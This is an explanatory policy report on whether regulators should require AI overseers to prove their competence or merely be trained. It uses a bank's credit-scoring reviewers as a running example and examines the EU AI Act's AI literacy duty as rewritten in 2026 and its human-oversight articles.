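# Should the law require AI overseers to prove they are competent, or only require that they be trained?

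## The two kinds of duty, and what counts as evidence of competence

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system or review its outputs, with power to correct, override or stop it. Legislators have made it a standard safeguard for AI in sensitive uses. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems used in areas such as hiring, medicine and credit scoring, and Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). These rules all rely on the overseer's competence, meaning the ability to do the oversight task, above all to notice when the system is wrong and act on it.

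Legislators can try to secure competent overseers through two kinds of duty. Under an outcome duty, an organisation complies only if it achieves a specified result, in this case demonstrably competent overseers. Under a process duty, which lawyers also call an obligation of means, it complies by taking specified steps, such as training its staff and recording the training, regardless of the result.

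Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications and employs 40 reviewers, who check the scores and can overturn them. The bank has put all 40 through a one-day course and filed the attendance sheets. That is enough to meet a process duty to train them. It doesn't establish whether the bank has met an outcome duty to make sure they are competent, because the attendance sheets don't show whether any of the 40 would spot a bad score.

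### Why an overseer has to be able to recognise errors

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its workings or outputs create a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In their account, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves decisions and is more than a formality, and it warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

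If the bank's system gets 5% of its scores wrong, 1,000 applications will contain 50 wrong scores and 950 right ones. A reviewer who overturns 60% of the wrong scores corrects 30 of them. If the same reviewer also overturns 4% of the right scores, that adds 38 errors, and the bank ends up with 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had no reviewer. If the reviewer overturned only 2% of the right scores, the total would be 39.

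In general, write *e* for the share of scores that are wrong, *h* for the share of wrong scores the reviewer overturns and *f* for the share of right scores the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With *e* at 5%, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong score as a right one. A reviewer who cannot tell the two apart overturns both at the same rate, and so can never meet the condition while the system is right more often than wrong. Such a reviewer changes nothing by approving everything, and does damage by intervening at random. (The sum treats all mistakes as equally costly. A bank might well count a bad loan as worse than a lost customer, which would move the threshold but leave the logic alone.)

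Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong, makes the condition harder to meet because it pushes *h* towards zero. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-generated suggestion for how to classify it. Wrong suggestions made the radiologists significantly less accurate at a task they already knew how to do, and even the experienced ones were affected.

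*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked without AI. A second had recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its recommendations as readily as the second group did. Professionals working without AI favoured women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men.

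Yet the participants often rejected the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take machine advice, rather than to automation bias. People can override a system often and still let its particular fault through, because they do not override the faulty outputs. These overseers also looked qualified on paper, as about 94% had a university education and 44% had more than five years' experience. However, they had received a warning and no training, so the result does not show what a good course would have done for them.

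### Four rungs of evidence

The bank could show its supervisor four kinds of evidence that the 40 reviewers are competent: the training they received, their results on knowledge tests, the errors they catch on the job, and the harm they prevent. Each kind is closer than the one before it to the law's purpose, but also costs more to measure.

The bank can easily prove that it delivered training. Langer and colleagues imagine an auditor's checklist that includes the item "has received adequate training", and an auditor could tick it for all 40 reviewers in an afternoon. Whether the training was adequate is harder to establish. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and found the benefits of training overseers inconsistent, so an auditor cannot assume that a course worked just because the reviewers took it. Langer and colleagues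 accept that checklists are efficient but worry that they lead everyone to assume oversight is effective without ensuring that it is.

A test of knowledge provides evidence about each reviewer, not only about the course. It costs more because somebody has to write the questions, keep them out of circulation, revise them when the vendor changes the model, and decide what happens to reviewers who fail. It also doesn't show whether reviewers will apply what they know. A reviewer may correctly explain on Monday morning why scoring models misjudge the self-employed, then approve such a misjudgment without question in the sixtieth file on Thursday.

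Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, describe a fatal example of that gap in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software could not determine what she was. The human "driver", whose only job was to take over when the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone, a lapse that no written exam would have predicted.

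To find out whether reviewers catch errors on the job, the bank has to know where the errors are. It can pay experts to rework a sample of files, or it can plant known errors in reviewers' ordinary queues. Estimating a catch rate to within ten percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about 96 planted errors when the true rate is near one half. If each reviewer handles 60 files a day and the bank plants an error in one file per hundred, it can estimate the average catch rate of its 40 reviewers in four working days, but estimating a single reviewer's rate takes 160. The bank also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct scores, or it will reward people who reject everything.

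Langer and colleagues point out difficulties that the arithmetic leaves out. Designing and interpreting such studies takes specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the studies, since a new version of the model or a change of staff can make the old results useless. A bank whose vendor updates the scoring system every quarter would not finish measuring its individual reviewers by the method above before the next update.

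Gaube and colleagues use "effectiveness" to mean harm avoided, which is the hardest of all to establish. To learn what would have happened without the reviewers, the bank would have to let some applications through unreviewed, then wait years for loans to go bad. It would never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Where the harm is discrimination, the problem is partly conceptual, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. The bank could easily count complaints, but applicants seldom know that a wrong score caused their refusal.

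"Outcome duty" can refer to any of the three upper rungs. A law might allow only people who have passed an approved examination to review credit scores. It might require reviewers to catch, say, 80% of planted errors. Or it might hold the bank liable whenever an applicant loses a loan because of a scoring fault that a reviewer should have caught. All three demand results without prescribing how the bank achieves them, but they would cost very different amounts to enforce and would catch different failures, so an argument for outcome duties in general leaves open most of the question of what the law should require.

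A law can require test results and still impose only a process duty. If it obliges the bank to run planted-error tests and file the results, the bank complies by doing so, even if its reviewers miss nine errors in ten. The duty becomes an outcome duty only if a poor result puts the bank in breach. The same choice of wording arises in the EU AI Act's duty on AI literacy, which the EU rewrote in 2026. The Act uses "AI literacy" to mean the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way.

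### Three places for a rule to bite

Regulators faced this choice long before AI. Scholars of regulation had usually seen it as a choice between rules about methods and rules about results. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) added a third type, drawn from American rules on food, chemical accidents and toxic pollution. They sort rules by the stage at which each intervenes in a firm's activity.

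Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and specifies equipment or steps. For the bank, it could limit each reviewer to 60 files a day or require the screen to display the factors behind each score. Performance-based regulation applies to the output. It sets a measurable result, such as a catch rate, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies earlier than either, at the planning stage. The bank would have to analyse how its scoring system can go wrong, write a plan for catching those failures, decide what its reviewers need to learn, monitor the results and keep records, but the regulator would set neither the method nor the catch rate.

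A performance standard is an outcome duty. Process duties come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. "Give every reviewer eight hours on the following syllabus" prescribes a step, which makes it technology-based in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, even though the step is a training course. "Work out what training your reviewers need, provide it, and check that it is working" is management-based. The eight-hour rule is simpler to enforce, but it depends on the regulator knowing what a reviewer needs to learn.

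Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of regulation depends on how much it costs the government to measure the results it cares about, or a close proxy, and on how alike the regulated firms are, both across sites and over time. Where measurement is cheap, performance standards become viable, and they usually work better than prescribed methods because firms can look for the least costly way to comply. If most firms work in similar ways with stable technology, a regulator can find one good method and require it of everybody. Where results are expensive to measure and firms differ widely, neither approach works well, and the theoretical case for management-based regulation is strongest. Coglianese and Lazer add that management-based regulation may sometimes be the better choice in other situations too.

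The management option assumes that firms generally understand better than officials how their conduct causes harm, but lack the motive to act on that knowledge or share it. Requiring firms to plan is an attempt to put the knowledge to public use. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits only potential, because a firm may write a plan without being committed to the public goal, and then not follow it.

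### Applying the two conditions to overseers

Coglianese and Lazer count a result as measurable if the regulator can calculate it from inputs. Their example is carbon dioxide, because officials can project emissions from what goes into a process without a detector on the chimney. If hours of training predicted as dependably how well overseers catch errors, a regulator could just count hours, and the choice between outcome and process duties would matter much less. The inconsistent findings that Sterz and colleagues report suggest that hours are not such a dependable predictor. An examination might be a better proxy, but only if people who score well in it also catch more errors at work, which would need to be tested by experiment separately for each kind of oversight.

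Planted errors measure the result directly, and at the bank they seem practical, at least for the reviewers as a group. But a bank that chooses its own planted errors has an incentive to choose obvious ones, so the regulator would have to supply them or audit their difficulty. A uniform pass mark would also be harder for some banks to meet than others, since the faults of one scoring system may be obvious and those of another subtle. Coglianese and Lazer make the same complaint about performance standards in general, arguing that a uniform standard requires too much of some firms and too little of others when their costs differ.

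How alike the regulated firms are depends on how broad the rule is. People who check credit scores do much the same work at one bank as at another, but the AI Act's high-risk category covers many other jobs. Langer and colleagues observe that overseeing an autonomous vehicle may call for hours of sustained vigilance, whereas overseers in hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. No single syllabus would suit both. The work also changes over time, because models and their overseers change. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise overseers need, so a reviewer who is competent now may be less so within a year.

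Together, the two conditions favour an outcome duty for narrow, repetitive oversight where someone can say afterwards what the right answer was. They favour a duty to plan and manage where experts would disagree about whether an output was wrong, as in the review of AI-drafted legal advice on an unsettled point. The choice depends mostly on whether competence can be measured cheaply. That varies with the task and with how much effort has gone into building the measure.

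### Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based AI rules

Coglianese reached a firmer conclusion when he applied the framework to AI as a whole. He and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI varies too much for fixed rules. Systems differ in design, data and use, so they cause different harms. A self-driving car may misidentify a pedestrian, while a hiring tool may mark down women. General-purpose models add to the difficulty because even their developers cannot foresee how people will use them. Regulators therefore know too little to prescribe methods. Coglianese and Crum prefer what they call a leash, a flexible duty on firms to find and manage their own risks, with human oversight. They expect that personnel training "would almost certainly be a component" of any plan the law required.

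A companion chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), argues that performance standards are a poor alternative for general-purpose AI because they need a problem that the regulator can define in advance and a way to test for it, and because firms may learn to score well on the test without reducing the real risk. It concludes that management-based regulation is "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" the variety of general-purpose AI. The chapter makes an exception for tools with a single, well-defined function, where performance standards could still work. The bank's credit scorer looks like such a tool.

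Coglianese and Crum are also asking how to regulate AI systems and the firms that build and use them, rather than overseers, and the variety they describe is among systems. An overseer's performance is simpler to assess. Whatever the system, the overseer either catches a given error or misses it, and a planted-error test can record which without anyone understanding the model's internals. That weakens the case for giving up on performance standards for overseers but does not defeat it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as an error. For a model that does a hundred different jobs, that decision is about as hard as the one Coglianese and Crum think regulators cannot make.

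They acknowledge that their own remedy can fail. Without continuing supervision, they write, firms may "go through the motions" and produce the required analyses and plans with as little effort as possible, so some form of auditing is necessary. Coglianese had raised the same worry on his own in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. He warned that firms may take their duties seriously at first but later let them become "rote paperwork exercises". He wanted regulators to build the capacity to judge the quality of a firm's management, which is much harder than checking that a plan exists.

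An auditor at the bank would therefore need to check something besides the plan. If the auditor checks attendance sheets, the supervisor again learns only that training took place. If the auditor checks a log of planted errors and the share that reviewers caught, the bank has already paid to collect, under the management-based rule, the figure that a performance standard would need.

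## The EU's AI literacy duty and its rewriting in 2026

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers far more people than overseers. It applies to every provider (an organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name) and every deployer (an organisation that uses one). Both must attend to the AI literacy of their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, such as contractors. The bank with 40 credit reviewers has this duty towards all of them and towards a marketing assistant who drafts leaflets with a chatbot.

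The duty has applied since 2 February 2025. Its wording changed on 27 July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is part of a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws. It removed the only words in Article 4 about how much people had to know.

### Article 4 before and after

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prints both versions, which are compared below.

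| Element | 2024 text | Text in force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | "take measures" | "take measures" |
| What the measures are for | "to ensure" literacy | "to support the development of" literacy |
| Effort expected | "to their best extent" | Nothing stated |
| Level required | "a sufficient level" | None, and no duty to "guarantee any specific level" for any individual |
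| What to take into account | Staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected | The same |
| Role of public bodies | Nothing stated | The Commission and member states support firms, the Commission publishes practical examples, and the European AI Board adopts recommendations |

In both versions firms "shall take measures", and the words that follow give the purpose of those measures. "Ensure" normally requires a result, so a nursery that must ensure its gate is locked is in breach whenever the gate is unlocked. But "to their best extent" removed most of that requirement, because a firm that had done everything it could would comply even if some of its staff still knew too little. The 2024 text therefore imposed a duty of effort rather than a full duty of outcome, and the Act named the result to aim for without defining it.

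The 2024 text did not define the result it required, but a supervisor could still base an argument on it. Suppose the bank quizzed its reviewers after the one-day course, found that half did not know the scoring system was unreliable for self-employed applicants, and did nothing because everyone had attended. Under the 2024 text, the supervisor could have argued that this level of literacy was insufficient, that the bank knew it, and that the bank could easily have run a second course. Under the 2026 text, the supervisor would have to show that the bank's measures did not support the development of literacy, which is hard to do when half the reviewers learned that the system was unreliable for these applicants.

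Removing "sufficient" changes the duty more than adding the sentence about guarantees, since the old text did not demand a guarantee either. The new sentence does rule out one strict reading, in which "sufficient" was a minimum that each employee had to reach. It does not settle whether a firm would be in breach if it ran a course from which nobody learned anything, though a supervisor could reasonably argue that such a course does not support AI literacy.

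Official descriptions made the old duty sound stricter than it was. The short summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 4* page leaves out the qualifier "to their best extent". Recital 8, where the European Parliament and Council give their reasons for the change, also omits it and describes "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy". *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers (Clemens, 2026), repeats another commentator's summary that a duty to achieve a result became a duty to make an effort. It would be more accurate to say that the old duty already required only effort, and that the change removed the level of literacy the effort had to aim for.

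### What the Commission expected firms to show

The Commission had made the target hard to enforce more than a year earlier. According to the National Law Review, it published questions and answers on Article 4 on 7 May 2025. In *AI Literacy*, the European Commission answered that Article 4 does not require firms to measure what their employees know, but that firms should still ensure a sufficient level, which nobody had defined.

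The answers on proof were just as lenient. Firms needed no certificate and could keep an internal record of training or other guidance. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, said it would not impose strict requirements or mandatory training. When asked whether it would share a rubric for testing compliance, it offered more examples of what other firms were doing.

Under the guidance, a firm had to at least give its people a general understanding of AI, consider whether it was a provider or a deployer and what risks its systems posed, and fit its measures to the setting and to what staff already knew. The Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might well not be enough. It said that employees who write advertisements with ChatGPT should know about hallucination, the tendency of such systems to make things up, and that a person who checks a system's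 outputs needs skills specific to that system. Even staff with a degree in AI might need to learn about the risks of the tools their employer used.

This is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, and it sets no syllabus or pass mark. At the bank, the 40 attendance sheets and a memo explaining the choice of course would probably have satisfied it. That is the lowest of the four rungs of evidence, plus some reasoning.

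Firms could not learn what "sufficient" meant in practice from the repository of more than 40 literacy programmes described in the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission checks entries only for transparency and reliability, does not evaluate them, and warns that copying one creates no presumption of compliance.

The Commission updated its questions and answers on 27 July 2026, the day the new Article 4 took effect. Under the updated version, which Clemens quotes, firms still need no certificate and can still rely on internal records. So the amendment hardly changed what a firm has to keep on file. It brought the law closer to the Commission's existing guidance.

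The new text calls for practical examples from the Commission and recommendations from the AI Board, but Article 4 sets no deadline for either. The Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, is to set out "common objectives", but its recommendations are meant to help the Commission and national governments promote literacy. They would not by themselves specify what the bank's reviewers must know. Germany's supervisor, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), has issued guidance on the amended duty, *AI literacy*. For help at the European level, it refers firms to the existing repository and the questions and answers, but not to any examples or recommendations issued under the new text.

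### How encouragement became a duty again

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 went further. It would have removed the Article 4 duty from firms altogether, so a bank that did not train its reviewers would not have breached the article. The proposed wording, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) sets beside the original, kept the phrase "a sufficient level" but placed an obligation only on the Commission and the member states, which "shall encourage" firms to take measures. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, that encouragement could consist of training opportunities, information, exchanges of good practice and other non-binding initiatives.

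One reason for the proposal was the burden on firms, especially small ones. The other, as Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* explains, was overlap with the Act's separate competence rules for people who operate high-risk systems, meaning systems put to sensitive uses listed in the Act or used in regulated products.

In January 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, opposed removing the duty from providers and deployers. They said that any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

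The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted their joint report on 18 March, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The Commission's plan met resistance in Parliament, according to *AI training requirements should be reformed to be more practical*, a commentary from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

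The negotiators reached a deal in May. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as an "obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model" and says later changes to the regulation were mainly technical. Parliament formally approved the regulation on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It was published on 24 July and took effect three days later.

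The Commission had proposed replacing the duty with training opportunities, information and exchanges of good practice. Recital 8 keeps these measures as help for firms in meeting the duty, which is close to what the data protection authorities had asked for. But the duty no longer refers to a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, a standard that even the Commission's voluntary version had kept.

### The burden on small firms

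In recital 8, the European Parliament and Council cite "data" indicating that the old duty created an additional burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, but they give no figures. They also argue that a strict duty would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that firms should make literacy a priority whether or not they could face sanctions.

The worry about size is plausible. Most of the cost of a good course comes from working out what to teach, and the bank can spread that over 40 reviewers while a three-person recruitment agency cannot. But the old text already made allowances. A small firm's "best extent" is less than a bank's, and the required measures depended on the context in which the firm used AI. If uncertainty about "sufficient" was driving small firms to buy courses they did not need, the EU could have defined the word, or kept the stricter wording only for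 larger firms or riskier uses. Instead, it relaxed the duty for every firm, so the bank benefits too, even though the argument was about small firms.

The claim that firms will prioritise literacy anyway is weaker. Firms have a commercial reason to teach staff to use AI productively, but they have less reason to teach them to notice when a credit model unfairly rejects someone, because most of the harm falls on the applicant, who may never learn of the mistake.

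### Who enforces the duty, and when

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, are responsible for enforcing the duty. The Commission said they would begin on 2 August 2026, so firms had less than a week between the rewriting of the duty and its enforcement.

The size of the penalty depends on the country. Cabral (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Minho, noted that the original Act's list of fines did not include breaches of Article 4. Member states could add penalties under national law, but Cabral expected this to produce inconsistent enforcement. The Commission also referred firms to national law. It added that any penalty had to be proportionate, and that a penalty was more likely after an incident caused by a lack of training or guidance.

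People harmed by an untrained operator can also try to sue under national law, though the Act gives them no right to compensation. Cabral doubted that many would succeed, because a claimant would have to connect the missing training to a particular loss. A rejected loan applicant would need to show that the score was wrong, that the reviewer should have noticed, and that better training would have changed the outcome.

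Guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur suggests how supervision may work. The agency says that Article 4 does not require regular advance checks by the authorities, but warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. It advises firms to record the type, content and duration of their measures and who took part, so that they can prove compliance at any time. It also recommends that firms regularly evaluate whether their measures have met their objectives. These evaluations could show whether reviewers had learned anything, but the agency lets each firm choose the objectives and the method.

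In practice, then, a supervisor would come to the bank only after an incident, and the bank would answer with its training records. Under the 2024 text, a bank that had tested its reviewers might even have been worse off than one that had not, because poor results would have been evidence that their literacy was insufficient. The new text requires no particular level of literacy, so Article 4 no longer discourages testing. This is a point in its favour, although a court hearing a negligence claim could still hold the results against the bank.

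### Interface's proposal to match proof to role

On 25 August 2026, the Berlin think tank Interface published a policy brief on how employers could put the duty into practice. In the brief, *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) divide workers into three cumulative tiers according to how much they use AI and how serious the consequences could be, regardless of seniority or job title.

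The baseline tier covers everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors. They should know what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as fabricated output, bias and exposure of data. A record of awareness training is enough to document this. The operational tier covers people who must use a particular system for their jobs. They should understand how it fails, how to verify its output and when to escalate a problem. Their employer keeps training records for that system and a written explanation of why the training fits the role.

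The oversight tier covers people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. They need to be able to recognise malfunctions and drift (a gradual change in how well the system performs), detect bias, and judge when to intervene. Velasco and colleagues want this group to have a documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. At the bank, the marketing assistant would be in the baseline or operational tier, depending on how central the chatbot was to the job. The 40 reviewers would be in the oversight tier, so attendance sheets would not be enough for them.

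This answers much of the objection about small firms. An employer whose staff occasionally use a chatbot would have little to do, and employers would need evidence about individuals only where a missed error could deprive someone of a job or a loan. But the tiers are a proposal with no legal force, and the brief does not specify what the competence assessment should contain or what score would be enough to pass, so a bank could satisfy it with a ten-question quiz.

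Velasco and colleagues also make the sweeping claim that "no published evidence" shows any AI literacy programme doing what Article 4 asks. They offer three explanations. First, corporate training aims at productivity, so it teaches people to get good output from a system and neglects how the system can mislead them. Second, courses don't have to meet a minimum standard of quality, because the Commission requires no certificate and does not treat completion of any course as proof of compliance. Third, nobody has a suitable way to measure the results. For this they cite a 2024 systematic review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and general populations, that few had undergone more than basic validity checks, and that none had been tested across cultures.

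Lintner's review supports the point about measurement better than the claim about programmes, because it examined tests, and a lack of good tests for workers does not show that the workers learned nothing. The claim is also partly a result of the law's vagueness, since the 2024 text never defined a sufficient level and so no study could have shown that a programme reached it. The claim loses most of its legal significance under the 2026 text, because a firm no longer has to reach any level. It still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the courses make people better at spotting errors, which experiments would have to test.

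The brief exists in two versions with the same date. The PDF describes the amendment to Article 4 as part of a provisional agreement, although it had been law for four weeks. In the web version, Interface treats the new wording as in force and drops the claim that no published evidence exists, but keeps Lintner's findings, the three tiers and the advice on certification. Both versions support the narrower argument that employers lack a validated way to measure AI literacy at work.

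For that reason, Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates for now. They think that certificates awarded before anyone can measure learning would formalise the "box-ticking" that the market already rewards and make untested courses look rigorous. They want governments to commission a validated measure first, together with industry, training providers and researchers. Britain, by contrast, already offers free courses assessed against a government benchmark, and gives those who finish them a digital badge meant to signal their competence to employers. Velasco and colleagues cite the benchmark as proof that such a thing can work, but they report no evidence that badge holders use AI more safely than other people, so by their own standard the badge came too early.

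### Two explanations of box-ticking

Critics of the old duty also complained of box-ticking, which they blamed on the duty itself. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which supported the Commission's plan to replace the duty with encouragement, argued that legal training requirements produce one-off, abstract courses because these end in a certificate that an employer can show to an inspector. It preferred continuous, informal learning built around particular occupations.

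The Commission had said plainly that nobody needed a certificate, so if firms were collecting them anyway, the pressure must have come from somewhere else. A likely source is uncertainty, because a firm that doesn't know what "sufficient" means, and has no accepted way to measure it, will choose whatever looks most official. The foundation's account and Interface's are compatible up to this point but differ on the remedy. The foundation wanted to remove the legal pressure, while Velasco and colleagues want to give firms something better to measure.

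Firms still have a reason to keep records after the target's removal, and the German supervisor advises them to do so in order to prove compliance. Clemens tells freelancers that a one-page note on their use of AI, which takes about thirty minutes to write, and a dated list of what they have read or watched will be enough. That is sensible advice for a freelancer who translates texts with a chatbot, but a supervisor could not tell from such records whether the bank's reviewers can recognise a bad score.

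The foundation also argued that technical and organisational safeguards are more reliable than training. It compared training to urging drivers to buy a parking ticket, and safeguards to a barrier at the exit. An employer worried about leaks of trade secrets, for example, should choose a system that cannot leak them. This argument is good when applied to the general workforce but poor when applied to overseers, because the bank employs reviewers to catch the wrong scores that its technical safeguards miss.

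The foundation also argued that firms are still experimenting with AI, so courses have few stable routines to teach. That may be true of an office trying out chatbots, but it is less true of credit scoring, where reviewers do the same task with the same system every day and the bank can collect examples of the system's mistakes.

The best defence of a flexible duty is the Bundesnetzagentur's point that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution", because needs depend on the systems a firm uses, the risks, the tasks and what staff already know. Article 4 covers the marketing assistant, the credit reviewers and nearly everyone else in Europe who uses AI at work, and a process duty is a reasonable choice for such a broad group. But needs vary less when the law singles out one job. The 40 reviewers could all take the same test on the same scoring system, and the bank could set that test without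 waiting for a universal scale of AI literacy.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment kept this requirement for credit scoring but postponed it to 2 December 2027. From August 2026 until then, supervisors can enforce the softened literacy duty at the bank, but not the stricter rule on its reviewers' competence.

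## Rules on the competence of people assigned to oversee AI

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides responsibility for competent oversight between the provider, which must build a system that people can oversee effectively (Article 14), and the deployer, which must assign suitable people to oversee it (Article 26(2)). At the bank, the vendor of the scoring system has the first duty and the bank has the second. If a reviewer misses a bad score, the vendor may be at fault because the problem was hard to see on the screen, or the bank may be at fault because the reviewer didn't understand what the screen showed.

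### The vendor's duty under Article 14

Article 14(4), as Osborne Clarke prints it, requires the vendor to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it malfunctions, to interpret its output correctly, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. The vendor must also enable them to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system, for example with a stop button.

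The vendor only has to enable these things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It could meet much of the requirement with a screen that shows the reasons for each score and a button that reverses the score, even if the reviewers at a particular bank never read the reasons. The item on automation bias requires especially little, since a reviewer can know about the tendency and still give in to it.

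An inspector could check much of this without meeting a reviewer. The vendor's instructions must describe the oversight measures and any known circumstances that affect the system's accuracy, and the vendor must demonstrate compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) points out that the technical documentation must also include an assessment of the oversight measures. (VDE, a German engineering association, sells consulting on the subject.) The inspector can read these documents, try to reverse a score and press the stop button. But somebody would have to test the screen on people to find out whether it helps them notice errors.

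### The bank's duty under Article 26

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. This is much closer to an outcome duty than Article 4. A firm can satisfy Article 4 by taking suitable measures, but it breaches Article 26(2) if it assigns somebody who lacks the necessary competence, whatever measures it took. Since the article lists competence and training separately, training alone cannot be enough. The Act itself also sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26(2), but sets none for breaching Article 4.

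But the Act doesn't define "necessary" or prescribe a test. Article 26 also has no equivalent of the vendor's duty to demonstrate compliance on request. The bank must cooperate with the authorities, but the article doesn't require it to keep evidence that its reviewers are competent. The bank must therefore assign competent reviewers, but it has no clear duty to prove their competence.

An inspector could still learn from the bank who its reviewers are, what training they had, whether they may overturn a score without a manager's approval, and how many files they handle a day. Before first using the system, the bank must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, describe how it will carry out human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. It must keep the automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

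The inspector could compare logged scores with final decisions to calculate how often each reviewer overrides the system. A reviewer who has never overridden it in 10,000 files deserves a closer look. However, the override rate alone is a poor measure of competence. If 50 scores in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer overturns those 50. A reviewer who overturns 50 at random has the same override rate but corrects only two or three of the wrong scores on average.

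The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A second reviewer helps even if nobody measures either one's competence, but the benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 40% of false matches, 16% would get past both if their errors were independent, and up to 40% if they trusted the system for the same reasons.

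### The timetable and the missing guidance

Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation by the European Parliament and Council also exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

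The bank could therefore put its scoring system into service in November 2027 and stay outside Article 26(2) as long as the design did not change significantly. Its vendor updates the system every quarter, so the bank and its supervisor may disagree about which update was significant. The answer would determine whether the Act required the reviewers to be competent, although their work would be the same either way.

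Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. The Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced only one such standard for the Act, on providers' quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

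The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and set a deadline of 7 October for public comments. The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias and on training material for overseers, but only one clause has a heading that presents it as a competency requirement for reviewers, and it concerns remote biometric identification.

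In February, VDE had expected the standard to cover instructions for use that state what competence a deployer's overseers need. That would give the bank a written specification from the company that knows the system's faults best. But the vendor would have a reason to set low requirements, since a bank may prefer a product that less skilled staff can oversee. The scope note in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's entry for the same draft, describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard may therefore give a bank little help in deciding how to test its reviewers.

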